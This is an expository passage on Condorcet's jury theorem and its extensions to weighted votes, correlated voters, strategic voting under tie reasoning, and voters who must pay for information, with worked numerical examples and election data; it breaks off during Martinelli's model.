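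Yet Ben-Yashar and Zahavi's main theorem is that adding one informed voter and one coin-tosser raises the accuracy of a group that already consists of such informed voters and at least one coin-tosser. The informed voter improves the group. The coin-tosser then joins an even-numbered group, so the added vote matters only in a tie, which a coin would have broken anyway. Extending the vote to equal numbers of informed and clueless people therefore does no harm in this model.

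Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two voters, even ones only slightly better than coins, improves a majority if their log-odds weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member. For example, voters with competences 0.6 and 0.65 improve a group whose members all have 0.7, although they lower its average. When all existing members are equally competent, the condition is also necessary. Two newcomers at 0.61 help a group at 0.7, but two at 0.60 hurt it.

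Admitting thousands of newcomers can have the opposite effect from admitting two, so this result does not by itself support a strict entry test. Suppose 101 voters with competence 0.6, whose majority is right with probability 0.98, consider admitting people with competence 0.51. A hundred newcomers reduce accuracy to 0.94, and about 800 reduce it to 0.89, the lowest point. Once about 8,500 have joined, accuracy is higher than it was originally, and it keeps rising towards 1 as more join. Accuracy recovers because the newcomers' expected surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to their number, while the random variation in their votes grows only with the square root of that number.

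The declining edges give a sharper test of Paroush's advice. When h = 0.4 and a = 1/4, excluding everyone whose edge is below 0.01 leaves 3,125 voters with an accuracy of about 0.97, which later arrivals can never raise. With no exclusions, a million voters reach 0.9995. Any fixed cut-off keeps accuracy below 1 in the same way, because it leaves a finite committee of fallible people. At h = 1/2, including the late voters makes little difference. The advice works only when h is above 1/2. For h = 0.6, the first fifteen or so voters alone have an accuracy of about 0.77, and accuracy falls towards one half as everyone else joins. Paroush's own example is an extreme case of this, since the best committee there is the first voter alone.

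Whether to exclude near-random voters depends on whether their combined edge grows faster than √n, so being close to a coin flip isn't enough reason to exclude a voter.

### Weighting votes instead of excluding voters

When weak voters make a group less accurate, it is because simple majority gives their votes the same weight as everyone else's. Romaniega Sancho describes a group of five in which two experts have competence 0.9 and the other three members have 0.6. Simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than one expert alone. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as each other member's, accuracy rises to 0.927. The three weaker members then decide the outcome only when the experts disagree, and their majority is right more than half the time.

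Berend and Kontorovich (2013) showed in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that the error of the optimal rule tends to zero if and only if the sum of each voter's edge times their log-odds weight tends to infinity. For a small edge e the weight is about 4e, so each voter adds about 4e² to the sum. With edges of a·i^(−h), the sum diverges for every h up to and including 1/2. Optimal weighting therefore brings accuracy to 1 even in the borderline case h = 1/2, though slowly. With a = 1/4, a million voters reach about 0.97 with optimal weights and 0.84 without. For h above 1/2 the sum stays finite, so no weighting brings accuracy to 1. Excluding voters doesn't either, since it is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

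All of this assumes that whoever sets the weights knows the voters' competences. Berend and Kontorovich also consider weights based on a track record, which may be as short as one past question. With only one question, their rule counts a vote as cast if the voter got that question right and reverses it otherwise. The counted vote is correct if the voter was right both times or wrong both times. The probability of this is 1/2 + 2e², so an edge of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02. By the 1998 theorem, applied to these smaller edges, the rule makes a large electorate reliable only if h is below 1/4, while an ordinary majority vote does so for any h below 1/2.

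## From the 1990s on: votes that are not independent

Condorcet's theorem and the exact condition of 1998 both assume that voters make their mistakes independently. People who rely on the same newspaper do not, because if it misleads one reader it probably misleads many. Polling more of its readers then does little to correct the error.

### How correlation changes the standard deviation

Suppose that each voter is right about half the time and that every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the votes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the number of correct votes now has two parts. Each of the n votes contributes 1/4, as before, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ/4. Dividing the total by n² gives

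variance of the vote share = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(4n)

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar 1/(4n). With any fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation tends to √ρ/2 instead of zero.

The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the n correlated voters. If every pair of votes has the same positive correlation ρ, this number equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

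| Correlation | Effective number, 100 voters | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 9,901 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Two voters who are each right half the time, and whose votes have a correlation of 0.01, agree on 50.5 percent of questions instead of 50 percent, a difference too small to notice. But a million voters form about half a trillion pairs. If every pair has this correlation, the standard deviation of the vote share is 5 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent voters. If the million voted independently, it would be 0.05 points. For an edge of 0.01, the correlation therefore reduces the standardised excess from 20 to 0.2.

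The 1/√n scale still holds if the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With ρ = k/n, the standard deviation is close to √(1 + k)/(2√n), which is larger than for independent votes by only a constant factor. Suppose the electorate consists of households of four who always vote alike, and different households vote independently. Each voter is then perfectly correlated with three others and uncorrelated with everyone else, so the average correlation is 3/(n − 1). The standard deviation doubles, so a 0.977 chance of a correct majority requires an edge of 2/√n instead of 1/√n.

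If the correlation shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the standard deviation of the vote share is about √ρ/2 in a large electorate, and the edge must be much larger than that for the majority to be reliably correct.

### How much correlation the theorem can bear

The economist Krishna Ladha published three papers on correlated votes in the 1990s. According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, the earliest of them (1992) shows that a majority still becomes reliable as the electorate grows if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (For voters with competence near one half, covariance is about a quarter of the correlation.)

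Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, allow votes to depend on one another in any way. They assume only that average competence stays above one half and that the standardised excess, calculated with a standard deviation that includes the effect of correlation, tends to infinity. Accuracy then tends to 1, by the same Chebyshev argument as for independent votes. If the edge is fixed, it is enough for the average covariance to tend to zero, however slowly, but if the edge e is shrinking, the average covariance has to become small compared with e². An edge of n^(−0.4), which is ample for independent voters, therefore requires an average covariance that falls faster than n^(−0.8).

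Peleg and Zamir also show that if the covariances add up to zero or less, the 1998 condition for independent voters is still sufficient. Their proof also works if the covariances add up to at most a fixed multiple of n, as they do with the households.

Pivato proves that the average covariance vanishes in large social networks that are not too densely connected, and that it still vanishes after voters discuss the question, as long as nobody is too influential. As a rough guide, if each voter's errors are correlated with those of at most 150 other people, a million voters are equivalent to at least 6,600 independent ones. A newspaper or broadcaster that reaches a fixed fraction of the electorate does more damage, because the number of people who share its errors grows with n.

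### Why the variance does not determine accuracy

The normal formula for accuracy works only if the vote share is nearly normal, which it may not be when votes are correlated. In each of the four electorates below, voters have an average competence of 0.60 and every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.02, so for any given n the vote share has the same mean and variance in all four.

| How the voters' competence varies between questions | Limiting accuracy of the majority |
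|---|---|
| 0.48 on a quarter of questions, 0.64 on the rest | 0.75 |
| Normally distributed around 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 on every question, but on 2 percent of questions everyone copies one voter | 0.992 |
| 0.72 on a quarter of questions, 0.56 on the rest | 1 |

The standardised excess tends to 1.44 in every row, but Φ(1.44) = 0.93 is the probability of a correct majority only for the normal distribution. A majority fails when the share of correct votes falls below one half, and the variance alone doesn't determine how often that happens. In the bottom row, the share settles near either 0.72 or 0.56 rather than its mean of 0.60, and the majority is correct in both cases because both values are above one half.

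All four electorates are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes stays the same if voters swap places. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable votes behaves as if all voters shared one randomly drawn competence and, given that competence, voted independently. Peleg and Zamir use this to show that, for exchangeable votes, accuracy tends to 1 if and only if the randomly drawn competence is certain to be above one half.

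For votes that are not exchangeable they have no complete answer, but they prove that too much variance rules out reliability. If the average competence tends to p and the majority becomes almost surely right, then

limiting variance of the vote share ≤ (p − 1/2)(1 − p)

When the average or the variance doesn't converge, the condition uses the lowest value that the sequence keeps approaching. The variance is limited because the share of correct votes must almost always be between 1/2 and 1. A quantity in that range with mean p has its largest variance, (p − 1/2)(1 − p), when it takes only the two end values. For equally competent voters, this limits the correlation between votes to 1 − 1/(2p), which is 1/6 at a competence of 0.6 and only 0.02 at 0.51. A second necessary condition limits the share's average distance from its mean to 2(2p − 1)(1 − p), and neither condition implies the other.

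An electorate can meet these limits and still not become reliable. For every permitted combination of mean and variance, except when p = 1, Peleg and Zamir construct one electorate that becomes reliable and another that does not.

### Better than one voter, but fallible

Ladha (1993) also studied exchangeable votes, and asked whether a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) list Ladha's assumptions in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. The distribution of the common competence must either have a mean above one half and be symmetric with a single peak or a beta distribution (a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1), or lie entirely above one half. In all three cases the majority is at least as reliable as one voter. Ladha claimed that it is strictly more reliable, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this is false if everyone is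 always right.

In 1995 Ladha turned to contagious opinions, which Sven Berg had modelled with an urn two years earlier. In one example, the urn starts with six balls marked "right" and four marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same kind. Every voter is right with probability 0.6, but early votes influence later ones. The share of correct votes can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. It settles above one half with probability 0.746, so the majority in a very large electorate of this kind is right about three times in four. If voters instead keep the balls they draw, each correct vote makes the next vote slightly less likely to be correct. Pivato reports that the majority becomes reliable in this case.

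Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise Ladha's 1993 result and explain where the correlation between votes comes from. They imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still study the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories. If the balance sheets look healthier than the banks are, most of the panel will make the same mistake.

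Their solution is to treat votes as independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter. They call the state together with all these shared influences the decision problem. Their theorem assumes that

- votes are independent, given the problem;
- all voters have the same competence on any one problem, though it may differ between problems;
- a competence of 1/2 + x is at least as likely as one of 1/2 − x, for every x above zero.

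Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy never falls as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it tends to

P(competence above 1/2) + ½ × P(competence exactly 1/2)

where P is the probability over problems. The limit is below 1 unless competence is certain to exceed one half. Large groups are therefore better than small ones but still fallible.

In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, competence is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 20, 10 and 5 percent respectively. A single voter is right 57 percent of the time and a very large group 65 percent of the time. A group of 101 already reaches 64.7 percent, so millions of extra voters would add almost nothing. Further improvement requires raising competence above one half on more problems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann hope education and discussion can do.

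Without the assumption that high competence is at least as likely as low competence, a larger group can be less accurate than a single voter. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49, so that voters average 0.74. A larger group is more likely to get the misleading problems wrong, so overall accuracy falls from 0.74 for one voter to 0.71 for 101 voters and 0.51 for 10,001. This example violates the assumption because a competence of 0.49 is more likely than one of 0.51. Whether real voters satisfy the assumption depends on how often their shared evidence misleads them, which Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate but do not measure.

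The critical scale still applies to each problem separately. On a problem where competence is within about 1/√n of one half, chance in the individual votes can decide the outcome. If competence varies smoothly across problems, the share of such problems shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the electorate grows.

### Two elections measured against coin tosses

If n voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin, the lead has a standard deviation of √n votes. In the official count of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes and Al Gore 2,912,253. For their combined 5,825,043 votes, the standard deviation would be 2,414, so Bush's lead of 537 was 0.22 standard deviations. Coin tosses would give one candidate or the other a larger lead more than four times out of five.

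In the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, 17,410,742 people voted to leave and 16,141,241 to remain. The lead of 1,269,501 votes was 3.8 percent of the total. If every voter had tossed a fair coin, the standard deviation of the lead would have been 5,792 votes, so the actual lead was 219 standard deviations.

These figures compare the leads with one kind of chance variation, and do not show which result was right. The referendum also does not prove that its voters were dependent, since independent voters who each chose to leave with probability 0.519 would easily produce such a lead. But in 98 out of 100 reruns, the share of such voters choosing to leave would be within 0.02 percentage points of 51.89 percent. A different month or a different campaign would very likely have moved the share more than that. With a correlation of 0.01 between votes, the same lead would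 be 0.38 standard deviations.

### Leads in small and large electorates

Measuring how much election results vary requires many elections. If voters toss coins, an electorate with a hundred times as many people should have a percentage lead one tenth as large. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction because some proposals for allocating votes between states or countries depend on it. Using each state's results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, they fitted a curve in which the percentage lead is proportional to n^α. Coin-tossing implies α = −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, which means that the lead is about half as large when there are a hundred times as many voters.

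They found much the same in elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and in European national elections. The fitted exponents were all closer to 0 than to −0.5, and an exponent of −0.1 roughly fits the data as a whole.

Leads in real elections are also usually much larger than they would be if voters tossed coins. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) count about 20,000 contested House elections over a century, of which about 500, or 2.5 percent, ended with a lead of less than 1,000 votes. If 200,000 voters in a district each tossed a fair coin, the lead would be that small about 97 percent of the time.

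Gelman, Katz and Bafumi attribute the difference to swings in opinion that affect whole states, regions or the country. To test this, they shifted each year's presidential results so that the national vote was even, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random into imaginary states. This removed the swings that districts in a state share, and the exponent became −0.494, close to the −0.5 of the square-root relationship. The shuffling made districts independent of one another, but people within a district still vote in a correlated way, so the leads remain far larger than they would be if each person voted by tossing a coin.

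According to estimates in the 2002 paper, the national swing from one presidential election to the next has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points of the vote. The vote share among about 70 people voting by independent coin tosses would vary as much.

A simple model in the same paper shows how local ties could produce exponents between −0.5 and 0. The voters are the last generation of a family tree in which every parent has k children. Each child takes its parent's opinion with probability 1 − π and the opposite opinion with probability π. If two voters have the same parent, their opinions have a correlation of ξ = (1 − 2π)². Each further generation back to the common ancestor multiplies the correlation by ξ, but it also multiplies the number of relatives by k.

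If kξ is below 1, the correlations fall faster than the number of relatives grows. The average correlation is then of order 1/n, and the standard deviation still shrinks as 1/√n. If kξ is above 1, it shrinks more slowly. With two children per parent, the threshold is π = 0.146, and an exponent of −0.16 corresponds to π = 0.05. Gelman and colleagues do not consider the model a realistic description of voters, and it cannot match the overall size of the leads.

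Physicists have found a similar pattern in a much wider range of countries. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, use a model with three candidates in each constituency. Each candidate gets a random weight between 0 and 1, and voters choose each candidate with probability proportional to that weight. The candidates' popularity therefore varies as much in large constituencies as in small ones, and the lead averages about 20 percent of the votes cast, regardless of constituency size. With only actual turnouts as input, the model closely matches the distribution of leads in 32 of 34 countries. The exceptions are Ethiopia in 2010 and Belarus from 2004 to 2019, where other investigators had already questioned the elections' fairness.

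In *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (2025), Pal, Kumar and Santhanam report the same agreement in India, from polling booths with hundreds of voters to constituencies with about a million. They divide the leads by their average before comparing them, so the match shows that the distributions have the same shape, not that the average percentage lead is the same at every size. The exponents measure more directly whether the average percentage lead changes with size.

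All this rules out voters who toss coins, but Condorcet's voters are independent only once the state of the world is fixed. If each had a competence of 0.55, the expected lead would be ten percentage points in both a village and a nation, so they are consistent with a percentage lead that hardly depends on the size of the electorate. But with a fixed competence, every large election would end with nearly the same lead, and actual leads differ a lot. Support must therefore vary from one election to the next, as competence does between problems in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. We can't tell from election results how much of this variation is shared error, because people also vote differently when the candidates or their own preferences change.

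Shared swings also make a tie much less likely. If a million voters each toss a fair coin, the probability that any one of them is pivotal is 0.0008. If the vote share is instead normally distributed around one half with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the probability is 0.000008. With such swings, the probability falls in proportion to 1/n as the electorate grows, rather than 1/√n as it does with independent votes.

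## 1996 to 1998: voters who reason about ties

So far each voter has had some probability of choosing the right option, whatever their reasons for voting as they do. Suppose now that each voter receives a signal, a private and imperfect piece of evidence about the state. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that following one's signal can be irrational even when all voters want the right option to win.

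A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so each person may as well choose as if they are. But those votes depend on the other voters' signals, so a tie is evidence about the state.

### A tie that outweighs a voter's own signal

Han and colleagues illustrate the argument with their pandemic policy, which eleven people vote on by simple majority. They all want the policy if the virus is high-risk and not otherwise, and they think high and low risk are equally likely. Each receives a high signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low.

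Someone deciding alone would follow their signal. A high signal raises the odds of high risk from even to 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1, and a low signal cuts them to 1 to 6. Now suppose the other ten follow their signals and split evenly, so five of them got high signals and five got low ones. The probability of this is 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or 0.0015, if the risk is high, and 252 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or 0.20, if it is low. Dividing one by the other gives

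(0.09/0.24)⁵ = 0.375⁵ ≈ 0.0074

Multiplying by 2.25 for the voter's own high signal gives odds of about 1 to 60, so the voter should reject the policy whatever their own signal. Five high signals out of ten are far fewer than expected if the risk were high, and one more makes little difference.

This deviation helps everybody. The group is right with probability 0.877 if all eleven follow their signals, and 0.916 if one of them always votes to reject. But if they all reasoned this way and voted to reject, the group would be right only half the time. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no voter gains by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of this example, everyone with a low signal votes to reject, and everyone with a high signal votes to accept with probability 0.83. A tie then multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.444, which cancels a high signal's 2.25, so voters with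 high signals are indifferent between the two votes and willing to randomise. The group is right with probability 0.922.

Following one's signal is an equilibrium if a tie carries no information. This happens under simple majority when signals are equally accurate in both states and voters would be indifferent between the options without them. Even when following signals is not an equilibrium, a large electorate that did so could still almost surely be right. This is true in the example, where the expected share for accepting is 0.9 when accepting is correct and 0.4 when rejecting is correct. Austen-Smith and Banks objected to the theorem's account of how rational people vote, which does not settle whether its conclusion holds.

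### Good equilibria when voters want the same thing

Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that if all voters have the same aim, their best common strategy is an equilibrium. Suppose they all use the common strategy that makes the group most accurate. If one voter could improve the result by switching, all of them could improve it by making the same switch with some tiny probability, so the original strategy would not have been the best. Therefore, if a large electorate is reliable when voters follow their signals, it is at least as reliable in some equilibrium.

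Wit and Myerson reached similar conclusions by studying particular equilibria in which some voters randomise. As Han and colleagues report, these lead a large electorate to the right option with high probability. Bad equilibria exist too. If everyone votes to reject regardless of their signals, no single voter can change the result, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. (Groups can switch together, which this definition of equilibrium ignores.)

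Requiring a unanimous vote can also lead jurors to vote against their own signals. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) describes three jurors whose signals are right with probability 0.8 and who want to convict if guilt is at least 70 percent likely. If conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when the other two have voted to convict. If those two follow their signals, both saw evidence of guilt. Two signals of guilt and one of innocence make guilt 80 percent likely, so a juror with a signal of innocence votes to convict.

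Larger juries don't solve this problem. Under the unanimity rule, jurors with signals of innocence vote to convict with a probability that approaches 1 as the jury grows. With the same numbers, a very large jury in equilibrium convicts about 5 percent of innocent defendants and acquits about 53 percent of guilty ones. Large juries can still become reliable under rules that require a fixed fraction of the votes well short of unanimity.

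If people can abstain, some who think about ties may choose not to vote. As in Ben-Yashar and Zahavi's model, the right option leads by one vote more often than it trails by one, so a mistaken vote is more likely to affect the result than a correct one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse in 1996. McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013) models people who know how accurate their own signals are. In this model, someone in a large electorate votes only if their odds of being right exceed the square root of the ratio of correct to incorrect votes. If accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cut-off is about 0.71 and 59 percent of people vote, including some of below-average accuracy. McMurray proves that this turnout is also best for the group.

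### How likely is a tie?

Let n other people vote, with n even, and let each of them choose a given option with probability 1/2 + e. A tie requires n/2 votes for each option, so its probability is the number of ways to choose n/2 people out of n, multiplied by

(1/2 + e)^(n/2) × (1/2 − e)^(n/2) = (1/4 − e²)^(n/2) = 2^(−n) × (1 − 4e²)^(n/2)

Stirling's approximation for factorials puts the number of ways at about 2^n × √(2/(πn)). For small e, 1 − 4e² is close to exp(−4e²). The powers of two cancel, leaving

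probability of a tie ≈ √(2/(πn)) × exp(−2ne²)

The square root is the 0.8/√n that applies to an evenly divided electorate. The exponential factor shows how quickly ties disappear when one option is expected to be ahead. It equals exp(−z²/2), where z = 2e√n is the standardised excess. Heese (2020), in *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics*, puts the result in this form: the probability of a tie is the height of the normal curve at z divided by the standard deviation of the vote count. For 10,000 other voters:

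| e | Standardised excess | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0080, or 1 in 125 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.0048, or 1 in 207 |
| 0.05 | 10 | about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The exact value in the last row is 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴, which differs from the approximation because e is no longer tiny. At the critical scale, where e = c/√n, the exponential factor is exp(−2c²) for every n, so the probability of a tie falls only as 1/√n. If e stays fixed as n grows, the probability falls exponentially. With a million voters and e = 0.005, it is about 10⁻²⁵.

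What a tie reveals depends on how these probabilities compare between states. If the expected share is a distance e₁ from one half in one state and e₂ in the other, a tie is

exp(2n(e₂² − e₁²))

times as likely in the first state as in the second. With 10,000 voters and distances of 4 and 5 percentage points, a tie is more than 60 million times as likely in the closer state. Unless the two distances are nearly equal, anyone who imagines being pivotal in a large electorate becomes almost certain of the state.

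### Voters who disagree

McLennan's argument requires voters to share a common aim. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, drop that requirement and still find that large elections choose the full-information outcome, which is the option that would win if every voter knew the state. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, restate the result for two states, α and β, and two options, A and B.

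Each voter has a threshold of doubt between 0 and 1 and prefers A if the probability of α exceeds it. Some voters are partisans, who prefer the same option in both states. Voters don't know each other's thresholds, but they know the distribution the thresholds are drawn from. Signals are independent given the state, and no signal is conclusive. Partisans for each option make up less than half of the expected electorate, so A is the full-information outcome in α and B in β. The theorem is that in every equilibrium where all voters use the same strategy and partisans vote for their own side, the probability of the full-information outcome tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

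The proof shows that voters who imagine a tie must remain unsure of the state. Suppose they took a tie as near proof of α. Almost everyone except B's partisans would then vote for A, and A would be well ahead in both states. Signals favour A more often in α, so A would be at least as far ahead there. A tie would then be no more likely in α than in β, so it could not be near proof of α. The same reasoning rules out near-certainty about β. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) sets out the proof in a more general form.

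Because voters remain unsure, their signals change some votes. A's expected share is therefore higher in α than in β, by an amount that does not vanish as the electorate grows. If both shares were above one half, the share in β would be closer to one half, and a tie would be overwhelming evidence for β, which we have just ruled out. Both shares can't be below one half either, because a tie would then be overwhelming evidence for α. So A is expected to win in α and B in β, and their leads must be nearly equal, since otherwise a tie would again be overwhelming evidence for one state. These leads do not vanish as the electorate grows, so by the law of large numbers the probability that the correct alternative wins approaches one.

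In an example with 10,001 voters, 20 percent are partisans for A, 30 percent are partisans for B, and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Signals are right with probability 0.7, and α has a prior probability of 0.1. Sincere voters, who vote as if deciding alone, would almost always elect B.

| How people vote | A's expected share in α | A's expected share in β |
|---|---|---|
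| Knowing the state | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Sincerely | 27.9% | 24.7% |
| In equilibrium | 53.7% | 46.1% |

Sincere voting is not an equilibrium. A would trail by less in α than in β, so a tie would be far more likely in α, and voters who took this into account would move towards A. In equilibrium, B's expected share in β is 3.9 percentage points above one half, and A's in α is 3.7 points above. That small difference makes a tie about fifteen times as likely in α as in β, which more than offsets the prior odds of nine to one against α. Raising the prior probability of α from 0.1 to 0.5 would change the equilibrium shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

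### Close elections that still go the right way

The equilibrium shares in the example are closer to one half than the shares with a known state, but they do not converge to one half as the electorate grows. They do converge in the original 1997 model, where the state can take any value in a range, such as the severity of a recession, and A becomes more attractive as the state rises. A tie is likely only near the value at which the expected vote is tied. Voters who assume they are pivotal can therefore infer the state almost exactly, so their own signals rarely change their votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that the fraction of voters who use their signals tends to zero, and that a candidate who needs x percent to win gets very close to x percent.

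The full-information outcome still wins, because the excess vote share shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. A rough calculation gives the rate. Suppose A's expected share rises by b when the state rises by one unit. A voter who assumes a tie can then infer the state to within about 1/(b√n). One more signal shifts that belief by an amount proportional to its variance, 1/(b²n), and so changes the votes of a fraction of people of that order. Since b is proportional to the fraction of people whose votes depend on their signals, b is of order 1/(b²n), which makes it of order n^(−1/3). At any fixed distance from the borderline state, the standardised excess therefore grows like √n × n^(−1/3) = n^(1/6), so going from ten thousand voters to a million only about doubles it.

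Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that leads in presidential elections shrink less than this, with an exponent of −0.16 rather than −1/3. One reason may be that the theorem assumes voters know how support is distributed in the electorate, which real voters do not. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that if the distribution of preferences is uncertain, large elections generally fail to produce the full-information outcome. Voters then cannot infer the state as precisely from a tie, because a tie might mean that the state is near the borderline or only that one side has more partisans than expected. This seriously limits the theorem, since national opinion swings so much between elections.

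The theorem can also fail when voters want opposite things. A trade reform may help one industry in α and another in β, so news favouring α wins some voters over to A and drives others away. Bhattacharya (2013), whose results Heese and Lauermann summarise, found that the theorem holds if a randomly chosen voter always becomes more likely to prefer A as α becomes more probable. Otherwise, it fails for some combinations of prior beliefs, signals and voting rules.

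People also may not think about ties at all. McMurray lists evidence on both sides. Voters do abandon a favourite candidate who seems unlikely to win, and they behaved strategically in several laboratory elections, but in an experiment by Esponda and Vespa they didn't, even in a very simple setting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey describes experiments in which people seemed to respond correctly to others' strategies, apart from random errors. None of this shows that millions of voters could find equilibrium shares as finely balanced as those in the example, where a fifth of a percentage point determines what voters can infer from a tie.

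### Voters who use different strategies

The 1997 theorem applies only to equilibria in which voters with the same preferences and signals act alike. Heese and Lauermann give an example, which they credit to Justus Preusser, of an equilibrium in which such voters act differently. Everyone wants the right option, the states are equally likely, and each signal is right with probability r. Three voters follow their signals. Half of the others always vote for A and half always vote for B, so their votes cancel out and the three decide the election. With r = 0.6, the result is right with probability 0.648, however many people vote.

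This is an equilibrium. Each of the three is pivotal when the other two disagree, so each does best to follow their own signal. Without the vote of someone who always votes for A, B is one ahead among the people who ignore their signals, so a tie requires two of the three to have voted for A. That means one more signal for A than for B. Even if this person's own signal favours B, the evidence is exactly balanced, so they are willing to vote for A. The same argument, with A and B swapped, applies to someone who always votes for B.

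The example fails if each voter has even a small chance of being a partisan for A and a small chance of being one for B. Any two voters face almost the same set of other votes, so their inferences from a tie can differ only by a limited amount. The example needs the largest difference that two signals can produce, and random partisans make the difference strictly smaller. Heese and Lauermann prove that if these chances stay above some positive minimum, every equilibrium leads to the full-information outcome in a large electorate, whether or not voters use the same strategy. They also allow the distributions of preferences and signals to differ across voters, within uniform bounds.

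### Learning the state and electing the right option

A vote count can provide ample evidence of which option is right even when the wrong option wins. Suppose A's expected share is 0.60 in the state where A is right and 0.55 in the state where B is right. With 10,000 independent voters, an observer who knows these expected shares can infer the state from whether A got more or less than 57.5 percent. That threshold is about five standard deviations from each expected share, so the observer will almost never be wrong. But A almost always wins in both states, so the election almost always picks the wrong option when B is right.

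The observer's success depends on the gap between the two expected shares. For independent votes, the observer can learn the state if

√n × (difference between the states' expected shares) tends to infinity

As before, the right option almost surely wins if √n times its excess vote share tends to infinity, but this condition must now hold in every state.

The gap between A's expected vote share when A is right and its expected share when B is right equals the sum of the excess vote shares in the two states. Here the excesses are 0.10 and −0.05, so the gap is 0.05. If both excesses are large enough for the right option to win, the gap is large enough for an observer to learn from, but it can also be large when one excess is negative. When the gap is only of order 1/√n, the observer gets some evidence but not proof. With a gap of exactly 1/√n, or two standard deviations, the best guess is right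 with probability 0.84.

A threshold of 57.5 percent would correct the election's outcome if people kept voting the same way. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey gives the general condition for juries: the fraction of votes required to convict must lie between the probability that a juror votes to convict an innocent defendant and the probability that a juror votes to convict a guilty one. But voters who reason about ties would change their votes. Even under simple majority, shares of 0.60 and 0.55 could not persist in the two-state version of the 1997 model. A tie would be at least exp(150) times as likely in the state where B is right as in the state where A is right, so everyone except A's partisans would switch to B.

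In other models, an equilibrium can reveal the state while the wrong option wins. *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese 2022) studies voters who must pay for information. In each state, a minority of them wants the opposite of what the majority wants. If the minority has enough at stake to become much better informed, there is an equilibrium in which its preferred option wins in both states. Heese calls an equilibrium informative if the difference between the two states' standardised excesses does not tend to zero. This condition is weaker than being able to learn the state with near-certainty, and it does not determine which option wins.

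## 2003 to 2026: voters who must pay for information

In most of the models so far, voters get their signals for free. Anthony Downs, an American economist, argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that learning about politics takes time and effort, while a single vote almost never changes the result. Someone who studies the candidates does all the work of learning but shares the benefit of a better decision with everyone else. Each citizen, Downs wrote, "is motivated to shirk his share of the costs". Because all citizens do this, the result does not reflect what they would want if they were informed.

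Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) separates two claims in this argument. The first is that each voter in a large electorate learns very little. The second is that the electorate therefore decides no better than a coin toss. The second does not follow from the first, because voters who know almost nothing can still form a reliable majority if their edge shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Martinelli worked out the conditions under which the edge shrinks that slowly.

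### How much a voter chooses to learn

In Martinelli's model, n people vote on two options, A and B, and each option is equally likely to be right. A voter is a partisan of A with probability ε, a partisan of B with the same probability, and otherwise a moderate, who wants whichever option is right. Electing the right option is worth r to a moderate. Moderates start with no evidence, but each can choose any x from 0 to 1/2 and pay C(x) for a signal that is right with probability 1/2 + x. C(0) = 0, and each further increase in x costs more than the one before.

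A better signal helps only when the voter is pivotal. Raising x slightly makes a correct vote more likely by the same amount, so the gain per unit of x is r times the probability of a tie. A moderate keeps buying until this gain equals the marginal cost C′(x), the cost of a little more accuracy:

probability of a tie × r = C′(x)

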